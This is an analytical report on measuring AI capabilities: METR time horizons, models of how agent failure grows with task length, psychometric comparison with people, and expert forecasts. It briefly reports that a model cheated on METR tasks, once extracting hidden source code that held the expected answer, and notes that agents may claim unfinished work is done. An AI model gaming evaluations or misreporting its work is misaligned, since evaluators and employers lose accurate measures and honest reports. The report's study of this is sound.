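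The machine would need the same total amount of reasoning in each condition, since two calls could otherwise double its thinking time. It could see every chart three times, in fresh sessions with memory off. A person would remember the chart, so each participant should see it in only one randomly assigned condition.

A thousand charts should be enough to measure fairly well how much the machine's accuracy drops when it has to combine abilities. If its result differed between two conditions on 15% of the charts, a measured drop of five percentage points would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. With 250 charts the margin would be nearly five points, so the true drop could easily be close to zero. Measuring the drop in humans would require a large group of participants, because results vary from person to person as well as from chart to chart.

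Developers have probably trained models on plenty of charts and sums, so the tester should repeat the experiment with a less familiar pairing, such as following spoken directions while looking for a change in a picture.

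## What long tasks show about combining abilities over time

A person can do a calculation from a chart in a couple of minutes. Most jobs also include work that takes days, and people doing it have to carry knowledge and goals from one day to the next.

The time horizon is the best-known measure of how AI systems perform on longer tasks. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it for METR, a research non-profit, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and found that the time horizon of leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

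### From human times to a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, then uses the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the task's length. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4.

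Each task typically has about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get usable times and used an expert's estimate instead.

An AI agent, which is a model in a harness that lets it act, then attempts each task, normally six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length)

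The log-odds are 0 when the chance of success is 50% and 1.39 when it is 80%. A more capable agent has a higher a, and b is how much its log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent's chance of success is 50%.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and b is 0.6. To reach 80%, its log-odds of success must rise by 1.39, which takes 2.3 halvings of the task length. Its 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of four hours, or 48 minutes. METR reads both horizons off the same curve, so the 80% horizon depends on the curve's shape as well as on how the agent performed on 48-minute tasks.

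METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent works for two hours, and that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can keep working. METR would treat 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. So the longer tasks do require an agent to carry knowledge and goals forward.

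The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour horizon means work that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. An experienced team member might need much less time.

### Readings beyond the end of the scale

METR's time horizon estimates rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 could complete some of the hardest ones. Only 31 tasks in the suite took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them.

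When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The next month, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
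|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The first may be too low, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, while the last includes credit for work the model didn't do.

In November 2026, METR published results from a new task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon of leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 16-hour warning was about the old suite and may not apply to these figures, because METR has added much longer tasks. But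 the human times for the added tasks seem to be estimates, judging by the description in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and any error in them would carry over into the horizon.

### A half-life for AI agents

If an agent can do an eight-hour task, it's not obvious why it can't do a 16-hour one, which might seem to be just two eight-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple answer. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, measured in human working time, and can't recover from a failure. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Its 50% horizon, h, then works like the half-life of a radioactive element:

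chance of success = 0.5^(task length / h)

Under this account, an agent has an 80% chance of success when the task length is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.322, times h. This is easy to check because the 80% horizon should be about 32% of the 50% horizon for every agent, however capable.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, figures from 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% |
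| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, figures from March 2026 | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 9% |

The table uses METR's estimates from its older suite for both Claude models. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the later figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*.

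Ord had only the first row when he wrote the paper, and he reasonably considered 25% close enough to 32%, given the noise. Claude Opus 4.5 fits much worse. With a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, it should have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes and fail only about 6% of 27-minute tasks, but on METR's curve it fails 20% of them.

The ratio isn't very stable, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio moved from one side of Ord's prediction to the other although the model hadn't changed. This may be partly because METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI to curve, they also found that difficulty hardly increased between two and 30 minutes. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes is within that range, so a small change in an agent's success rate could move the horizon a long way.

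Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a new analysis of METR's data that used the Weibull distribution, a more flexible curve with an extra number, k, for how the failure rate changes:

chance of success = e^(−(task length / s)^k)

Here s sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, which would make the 80% horizon about 15% of the 50% horizon. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets.

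### When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty

Ord had already mentioned a different explanation for such results in a footnote to his first paper. Tasks that take people equally long may not be equally hard for an AI agent, and mixing them can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on the hardest 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%. Its overall 80% horizon is about 28 minutes and its 50% horizon about 4 hours 46 minutes, almost exactly matching the result for Claude Opus 4.5. The failure rate stays constant within each task, but the overall rate falls sharply. About 21% of attempts fail within the first half hour, while only 2% of those that survive for four hours fail in the next half hour. By then nearly all the attempts on the hard tasks have failed, so the remaining attempts are mostly on easy ones.

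These numbers are invented to fit, but real tasks do differ in this way. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time.

Zhao (2026) proves the footnote's point in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve could come entirely from tasks with constant failure rates that differ from task to task. It could also come from failure rates that rise during each task. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of 9% therefore rules out a single half-life for all tasks, but it doesn't show that the agent becomes less likely to fail as a task continues.

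Zhao also proposes using repeated attempts at the same task to get more out of the data. With a constant failure rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task with the same rate. So if the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths, two attempts at the same one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task.

In METR's data, two attempts both succeeded more often than that. Zhao estimates that, for the median leading model, they both succeeded as often as a single attempt at a task of only about 1 hour 19 minutes in the older data and 1 hour 26 minutes in the newer. This suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Ord concluded. But it could also mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than human working time, without anything special happening late in a task. In the newer data,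 the evidence for a rising rate disappeared for every leading model when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The paper is a preprint by one researcher, who relied heavily on AI tools for the mathematics and code.

METR's human results suggest that people may sustain success better than machines as tasks get longer. People succeeded at about half of tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at only about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long (0.5⁸), but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord thought this might be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the figures pool people of different ability, which distorts the curve just as mixing easy and hard tasks does. The human advantage could therefore be real or a product of the pooling, and finding out would require having the same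 people attempt the same tasks several times.

### Success rates on real jobs

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few penalise a mistake severely or require careful use of limited resources. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the time horizon about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, since some paid programming looks like METR's tasks, but a one-week horizon on such tasks clearly doesn't mean that AI can do a week of any job.

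Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay on Ramez Naam's website, uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes the essay's own adjustment for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives horizons of roughly six hours, 41 times Google's figure, and roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's.

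Part of this gap comes from differences between the people used for comparison. An expert who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast as the outsiders METR times, so a task that counts as 160 minutes in METR's suite could count as 16 minutes at OpenAI. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The essay attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. The choice of tasks could also contribute, because employees don't hand over a random sample of their work.

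OSWorld 2.0 tests how well agents operate ordinary software by looking at their finished work. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Such a score shows how many whole jobs an agent can finish only if the test gives no credit for partial completion. With partial credit, an agent could average 73% by passing 73% of the checks on every job, without finishing any. An agent that did 73% of the jobs perfectly and never started the rest would have the same average and be far more useful. An employer who has to find and repair the missing 27% of each job may save little time, especially if the agent reports that everything is done.

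OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use human judges instead of automatic checks. In GDPval, professionals compare an AI's document or spreadsheet with one produced by a person in the same occupation, without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index gives agents whole freelance projects, and judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. This standard can be much harsher than GDPval's on long work. If a project has three parts and an agent has an independent 80% chance of doing each one acceptably, all three will be acceptable in only 51% of projects.

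### Research that needs judgment

Agents seem to struggle most with open-ended research. In one task in METR's November report, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of human-designed tests the same staff find useful, since that share could also be low.

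Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar result in July 2026 in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents did all the engineering on research questions from two unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results. That engineering was long work, with many steps that depended on earlier ones, so the length of the job alone doesn't explain why the agents failed. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

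One study measured how much agents achieved for a given amount of money on a narrower research problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. At that rate, people would gain about 4% for $10,000. METR let six models spend up to that amount per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

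METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain. The agents also started from a version that people had already improved 78 times, so the comparison is unfair to them if the human figure is an average that includes earlier, easier gains. In METR's earlier tests, agents had solved simple, cheap tasks faster than people but fallen behind as budgets grew and tasks got harder. In the speedrun, only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were better value than people up to any meaningful budget, and no model stayed ahead beyond about $3,300. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

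### Why long work goes wrong

Accumulated errors are the most obvious explanation. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. If it catches and corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, its chance of finishing with none uncorrected rises to 90%. Kwa and colleagues list the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons time horizons have grown.

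Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which researchers gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed, so the models only had to carry it out. In models that answered without reasoning first, earlier errors made later steps more likely to go wrong. Qwen3, when allowed to reason, stayed fairly accurate even at the hundredth turn. Asking a model to check its answer doesn't always help, because it sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

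Lost memory is another possible explanation. An agent that forgets why it rejected an approach on Monday may try it again on Thursday. Patel complained about the same gap when he discussed continual learning. But memory can't be the whole explanation, since Asawa and colleagues found that a system could use earlier material badly even when it was available.

An agent might also be unable to judge the quality of its work. METR found that agents score substantially lower when their work is judged as a whole instead of by an automatic check. Code can pass every test even though a colleague would refuse to add it to the project. An agent that missed the remaining problems would stop when a person who noticed them would keep working.

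Finally, Lee points out that at work it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and goals may change along the way. Kwa and colleagues found that agents struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information for themselves. This difficulty overlaps with poor judgment, because an agent without clear feedback has to decide for itself whether its work is good.

Of these explanations, poor judgment and messy settings fit the results best. Agents do worst on tasks where nobody can write an automatic check. The best agents now complete many week-long programming tasks when a program can check the answer, even though these tasks involve many steps and a lot to remember. If errors or forgetting were the main obstacle, agents should fail at these tasks too.

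There are two reasons not to be too confident about this. Automatic checks often give an agent feedback that helps it find its errors, so errors could accumulate just as often in both kinds of work but be easier to repair in tasks with those checks. Developers also train models heavily on problems with checkable answers, so agents may be bad at open-ended work partly because they have been trained on it less, and not only because of its length or the number of abilities it combines.

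### Experiments that could separate the causes

METR's existing data can't distinguish these explanations because each task has only one length. Zhao suggests cutting a long task into nested pieces and having the same agent attempt the first hour, the first two hours and the first four hours several times each. If the failure rate rose from piece to piece, differences between short and long tasks couldn't explain it. The pieces would have to be about equally hard, since the last hour of a task may contain its most difficult step.

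A tester could also make two copies of a run that is correct at the halfway point, plant a mistake in one, and have the agent finish both. If the agent finds the mistake, it can recover. If it makes more errors than in the unaltered copy on later steps that don't depend on the planted mistake, its earlier errors make later ones more likely.

Each of the other explanations suggests a different kind of help. An agent might spend a simulated week preparing a market report and usually produce one that the client rejects.

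| What the tester provides | Explanation it tests | What should happen if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| A complete and searchable record of earlier decisions | Lost memory | The agent stops repeating rejected approaches and contradicting itself |
| An expert's verdict on each draft, "good enough" or "not yet", without reasons | Poor judgment of quality | The agent keeps working and the final report improves |
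| A full brief, with the client's unstated wishes written down | Untidy setting | The first draft is much better |

The expert gives no reasons because a list of faults would do some of the agent's work. If the verdicts don't help, the agent may lack skill rather than judgment, meaning that it can't write a better report even when it knows the current one is inadequate. The tester should also try the kinds of help in combination. For example, a good brief might make the verdicts unnecessary because the agent could check its drafts against it.

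People would need to do the job under the same conditions, because an employee with no notes, no feedback and a vague brief will often produce a report that the client rejects too. The useful measure is whether the agent gains more from each kind of help than the employee does.

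## Whether separate ability scores can be compared with human scores

Scores for separate abilities are harder to compare between people and AI than finished work is. A client can compare a market report by an employee with one by an AI agent. But a tester has to infer an ability from performance on tasks, and a task that measures an ability in people may not measure the same ability in a machine.

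### DeepMind's three-stage protocol

Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system in three stages on the ten faculties they list. The tester gives the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, gives a large sample of adults the same tasks, and then works out what percentage of the adults the system outperforms on each faculty. Those ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

Each task should be unpublished and target a particular ability, and an independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people and hard for machines, and others should test the limits of human ability. The tester should use several formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. People should get the same instructions, examples and tools as the AI system.

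The protocol leaves important choices to the tester. For example, it sets no minimum sample size. If a system outperforms 50 of 100 people, its true percentile could easily be from 40 to 60. If it outperforms 500 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 47 to 53. In a sample of 100, one person having a good day could determine whether a system reaches the 99th percentile.

The meaning of "same conditions" is also not always clear. A language model receives text directly, while a person has to make out the letters first. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page, which seems sensible. Testers would need to settle similar questions, such as how long a model may think before it answers.

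Nobody seems to have carried out all three stages yet. DeepMind's own profiles are hypothetical, and neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Prunty and colleagues tested a sample of people. Testing people would also be difficult in practice, because one person could complete only a small fraction of the 19,535 test items that Prunty and colleagues used. A tester would have to give different people different items and combine the results statistically.

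### A human test may measure something else in a machine

A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the ability it is supposed to measure. In a digit-span test, the tester reads out a list of digits and the test-taker repeats them. People have to hold the digits in mind, so the longest list they can repeat is a reasonable measure of short-term memory. A language model can copy the list from its context, so a perfect score doesn't show that it can keep track of information that changes.

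*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests given to models, describes early studies in which models reached top human levels on the verbal part of a standard intelligence test. Other studies found that such abilities collapsed when researchers changed the tasks slightly. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites similar results for arithmetic, where changing the names in a problem could drastically alter a model's score. The names don't affect the sum, so the original score must have depended partly on something other than arithmetic. These studies are too old to show how fragile the models of late 2026 are, but researchers can test newer models by making the same kinds of changes.

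DeepMind answers that its framework concerns what a system can do, not how it does it. This is reasonable, since we don't judge a calculator by how it multiplies. But it justifies comparing the scores only if success on the test carries over to other tasks that need the same ability.

Psychologists check whether a test measures the ability it is named after by comparing it with other tests. Two tests of the same ability should correlate strongly with each other and less strongly with tests of other abilities. Suppose two memory tests correlate at 0.8 across many AI models, and each correlates at 0.4 with an arithmetic test. The memory tests probably measure something in common that isn't arithmetic. If they instead correlated at 0.4 with each other and 0.8 with the arithmetic test, calling them memory tests would be misleading, even if they measured memory well in people.

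### Published tests leak into training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions. Prunty and colleagues warn that psychologists' tests are especially vulnerable because they are typically small and the training data probably contains them or something very similar.

A moderate leak of test questions can change a model's percentile a lot. Suppose people average 50% on a 100-question test, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model would also score 50% on questions it had never seen. If it has memorised the answers to 30 questions and gets half of the other 70 right, it scores 65%. If human scores follow a bell curve, that moves the model from the 50th percentile to the 93rd.

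Keeping the questions private helps, but less so over time. Testing a commercial model usually requires sending the questions to the company's servers, and developers can still train on similar questions, as happened with the ARC-AGI tests.

Human scores can help detect whether a model has already seen a test's questions. The tester could write a second set of questions and confirm that people find it as hard as the first. If people score 50% on both sets, but the model scores 65% on the published set and 50% on the new one, earlier exposure to the published questions probably explains the 15-point difference.

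The way researchers choose questions can also put machines at a disadvantage. According to Kearns, BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks selected from a collection of 204 because no language model had beaten the average human rater on them. A low score on those tasks shows that models have weaknesses, but not how common those weaknesses are.

### The score belongs to a system, not a model

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on its harness. GPT-5's 57% on the list of ten components also depends on a setting, because Hendrycks and colleagues ran it in "Auto" mode, where the product chooses how much the model reasons.

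Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system because companies often don't disclose how its parts work, and the parts may not be separable. They admit that this can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet for the date of a battle, a history quiz tests its ability to search rather than its memory. Prunty and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which software keeps a record of objects a model can no longer see. This effectively gives the system object permanence, even if the model lacks it.

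Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but people with a search engine aren't showing what they remember either, so the test still doesn't measure what it was designed to measure. It would be better to test both with and without tools where possible, because testing without them better measures the ability, while testing with them better shows what the system can do at work. Both results apply only to the version tested. If the company changes the harness, the old percentile may no longer hold, even if the model is the same.

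### Abilities that everyone has

A list based on factor analysis can miss abilities that nearly all adults share, and asking people which abilities they use may not fill the gap. Prunty and colleagues had 410 employees choose the five most important of 18 capabilities for each of their main activities at work. The employees rarely chose object permanence, spatial reasoning or metacognition, probably because people don't notice themselves using these. Warehouse workers, for example, need object permanence to know that boxes still exist after the door closes.

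Researchers also disagree about which abilities to leave out. *CDT* (2025), a framework for testing language models, starts with 82 narrow abilities from CHC theory. It drops those that involve sight, sound or movement, then those for memory and speed, then those for specialist knowledge, which leaves 13. It then adds some that suit language models, such as breaking a problem into parts, for a total of 18.

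This list may be sensible for testing a chatbot's reasoning, but it is poor for comparing a machine with a person because it leaves out many of AI's known weaknesses. If Hendrycks and colleagues had dropped sight, hearing, speed and all three memory components, GPT-5 would have scored 36 out of 40, or 90%.

This objection applies less to DeepMind's list because the list also draws on studies of patients with brain damage, which can reveal an ability that every healthy person has.

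But its percentiles work badly for abilities that almost all adults have. Suppose almost every adult scores between 98% and 100% on a test of understanding that hidden objects still exist. A system that scores 97% and one that scores 30% would both rank below almost everyone, so their profiles would look the same. Only the raw scores would show that the first has nearly matched people while the second is far behind.

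### Whether AI abilities group as human ones do

A psychologist can learn a lot about a person from a short reasoning test because people who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others. Testers would have more reason to use human ability categories for machines if AI scores were correlated in the same way.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. They expected to find a general factor and four of the broad abilities in CHC theory: fluid reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge. The general factor was very strong, with an average correlation between tests of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. But the statistical model with four separate abilities failed, giving impossible negative variances for two of them.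 They found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading and writing.

Some of the correlations would be very odd in people. Scores on questions about law, ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.98 with scores on medical questions. Few doctors know much international law, because each subject takes years to learn, but a model can learn both in the same training run.

Better measurement partly explains why the correlations are higher for AI than for people. Some AI tests have thousands of questions, and models don't get tired. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than the human figure.

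Later studies, including *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), also found a strong general factor. The percentages below aren't strictly comparable because the methods differ.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation due to the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% (of the variation the tests share) |
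| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% after removing the effect of release date |

These figures don't show that models have a general mental capacity. Scores on different tests may rise together because newer models tend to beat older ones at everything. Similarly, shoe size would correlate strongly with vocabulary in a group of toddlers and adults, because both increase with age. Krakauer adds that developers train models on overlapping text and try to do well on the same known tests, which could also make the scores rise together.

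Kearns thinks the general factor is mainly a proxy for model size. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, and size explained about 47% of the differences in models' scores on it. When Kearns let size influence the abilities and allowed for an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, the analysis instead produced three factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

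However, the S-shaped curve seems to have caused most of this change. When Kearns used the curve without including size, the three shares were almost the same as with size included, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. So size explains some of the general factor, but much of it remains unexplained.

The three factors don't look much like human abilities. One groups counting objects with recommending films, and another groups spotting sarcasm with logical deduction. The third mostly covers tasks that require keeping track of something over several steps. Scores on each factor start to rise at a larger model size than scores on the one before, so the groups may partly reflect how large a model has to be to do a task at all.

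Krakauer's groups also differ from human categories. He puts school arithmetic problems with programming, and competition mathematics with graduate-level science, whereas a list of human abilities would probably put the two kinds of mathematics together. School arithmetic correlated at 0.90 with programming but only 0.47 with graduate-level science after the effect of release date was removed.

He also gives a weaker argument. When he removed the general factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and he takes this as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general factor. But removing a factor to which five tests contribute about equally forces the average to about −0.25, whatever the tests measure.

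*Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) also found that abilities that are similar in people don't necessarily correlate in models, at least in those with fewer than 10 billion weights. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) splits broad groups such as "language understanding" into several finer skills. The studies find different numbers of groups, but none finds the same set of groups as in people.

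A strong general factor also does not show how models compare with people. If every model in a study scored zero for long-term memory storage, there would be no differences to analyse, and storage would not appear as a factor.

### How the summary rule changes the headline

Even if every score in a profile is sound, the total depends on how someone combines them. Hendrycks and colleagues' total is an average of their ten components. The geometric mean instead multiplies the ten scores, each expressed as a fraction, and takes the tenth root. Both are versions of the power mean:

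power mean = (average of xᵖ)^(1/p)

Here x is each component's score as a fraction of its maximum. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average. As p approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p becomes very negative, it approaches the lowest component score. Lower values of p penalise weaknesses more. Prunty and colleagues use the same family of rules to judge how well a system suits a job, with a weighted geometric mean as their default.

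The last column shows what would happen if GPT-5 earned one of the ten points for memory storage.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with one point for storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27% | 57% | 58% |
| Median component | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Power mean, p = 0.5 | 15% | 49% | 54% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% | 10% |

GPT-5 scores more than half the maximum under the first rule and zero under the last two. The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive near zero. A single point for storage would raise it from 0% to 49%, although the system would still forget nearly everything. The average has the opposite fault, since it barely changes when a system goes from no lasting memory to a little.

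The best way to combine ability scores depends on the purpose. An average is useful for tracking broad progress, and a minimum is better for checking whether any ability is still missing. Readers learn very little from a headline that gives the total but not how it was calculated.

### What a claim of a match would have to report

A defensible claim about one ability might look like this invented one: "In November 2026, version 3 of this assistant, with its memory on and internet search off, outperformed 62% of 600 adults on four unpublished tests of learning." With 600 adults, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the system is very probably above the median of the population they represent.

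The tester should also say who the adults were and whether they had the same instructions and tools as the system. The system's score on each test should be reported too, because three very high scores could hide a failure on the fourth. Burnell and colleagues note that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task, so the report should include several runs and how much they varied. It should also give evidence that the four tests agree in machines, not only in people.

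To claim that a system matches the human average, the tester should decide in advance what shortfall would be too small to matter, perhaps three points, and then show that the true shortfall is very probably smaller. Finding no clear difference from people isn't enough. If people average 80%, a system scores 70%, and the margin of error on the difference is 15 points, the result is consistent with equality but also with a shortfall of 25 points.

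The claim would still cover only learning as those four tests measure it. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet established how scores on each faculty relate to performance at real work. A tester would need to show that systems with higher scores on these tests are also better at learning a real job before saying that a system learns as well as a person.

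## Forecasts of which abilities come last, and how they resolve

Most forecasts give a single year for AGI, which reveals little about what the forecaster expects to delay it. A few also give dates for separate tasks, and those dates imply an order.

### What AI researchers placed last

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. Respondents estimate when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also answer questions about "full automation of labour", which is defined in almost the same way but covers every occupation instead of every task.

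The respondent numbers below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
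| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. About 10% of those invited replied. According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey think it probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences the survey drew on.

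*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would build a payment website from scratch, write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a popular musician, and fine-tune a language model without help. Agents that can finish week-long programming tasks can very probably build the website, so that forecast looks right or a little too cautious.

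Respondents expected electrical wiring and difficult mathematics to take longer, according to DailyAI. VentureBeat gives 22 years (about 2045) for proving publishable theorems and 27 years (about 2050) for solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

By December 2024 the median date for solving a problem of that kind had moved later, to about 2054, while the date for all tasks together had moved five years earlier, according to Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In the year the first reasoning models came out, researchers had apparently become more optimistic about AI doing all tasks but more pessimistic about one of the hardest.

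The two dates also contradict each other, because machines that can do every task by 2042 could solve a Millennium problem by then, not 12 years later. Perhaps people who read "every task" think of ordinary work and forget mathematics that almost nobody can do. The order of abilities in these surveys is only a rough guide to what researchers believe.

### Why occupations come after tasks

The 56-year gap between tasks and occupations is even stranger, because an occupation consists of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date for occupations to the time businesses take to adopt a technology. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) instructed respondents in its definitions to consider feasibility, not adoption, so this explanation holds only if many of them ignored the instruction.

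Respondents may instead think that a job is more than its tasks. A machine that could draft a contract, check a reference and calm a client might still be unable to decide which of these to do at a given moment. If respondents had that in mind, the gap would be a forecast that combining abilities comes last. That forecast would be very tentative, because the surveys never ask about combining abilities and the researchers who ran them say they don't know why the gap is so large.

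In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) pooled the answers to the two questions and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The tasks question alone had given a 50% chance by 2047.

### A Millennium problem before the wiring

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Millennium problem about singularities in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»* notes that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published different but related results at almost the same time. Mathematicians haven't yet validated OpenAI's solution, and Todd warns that validation could take several years.

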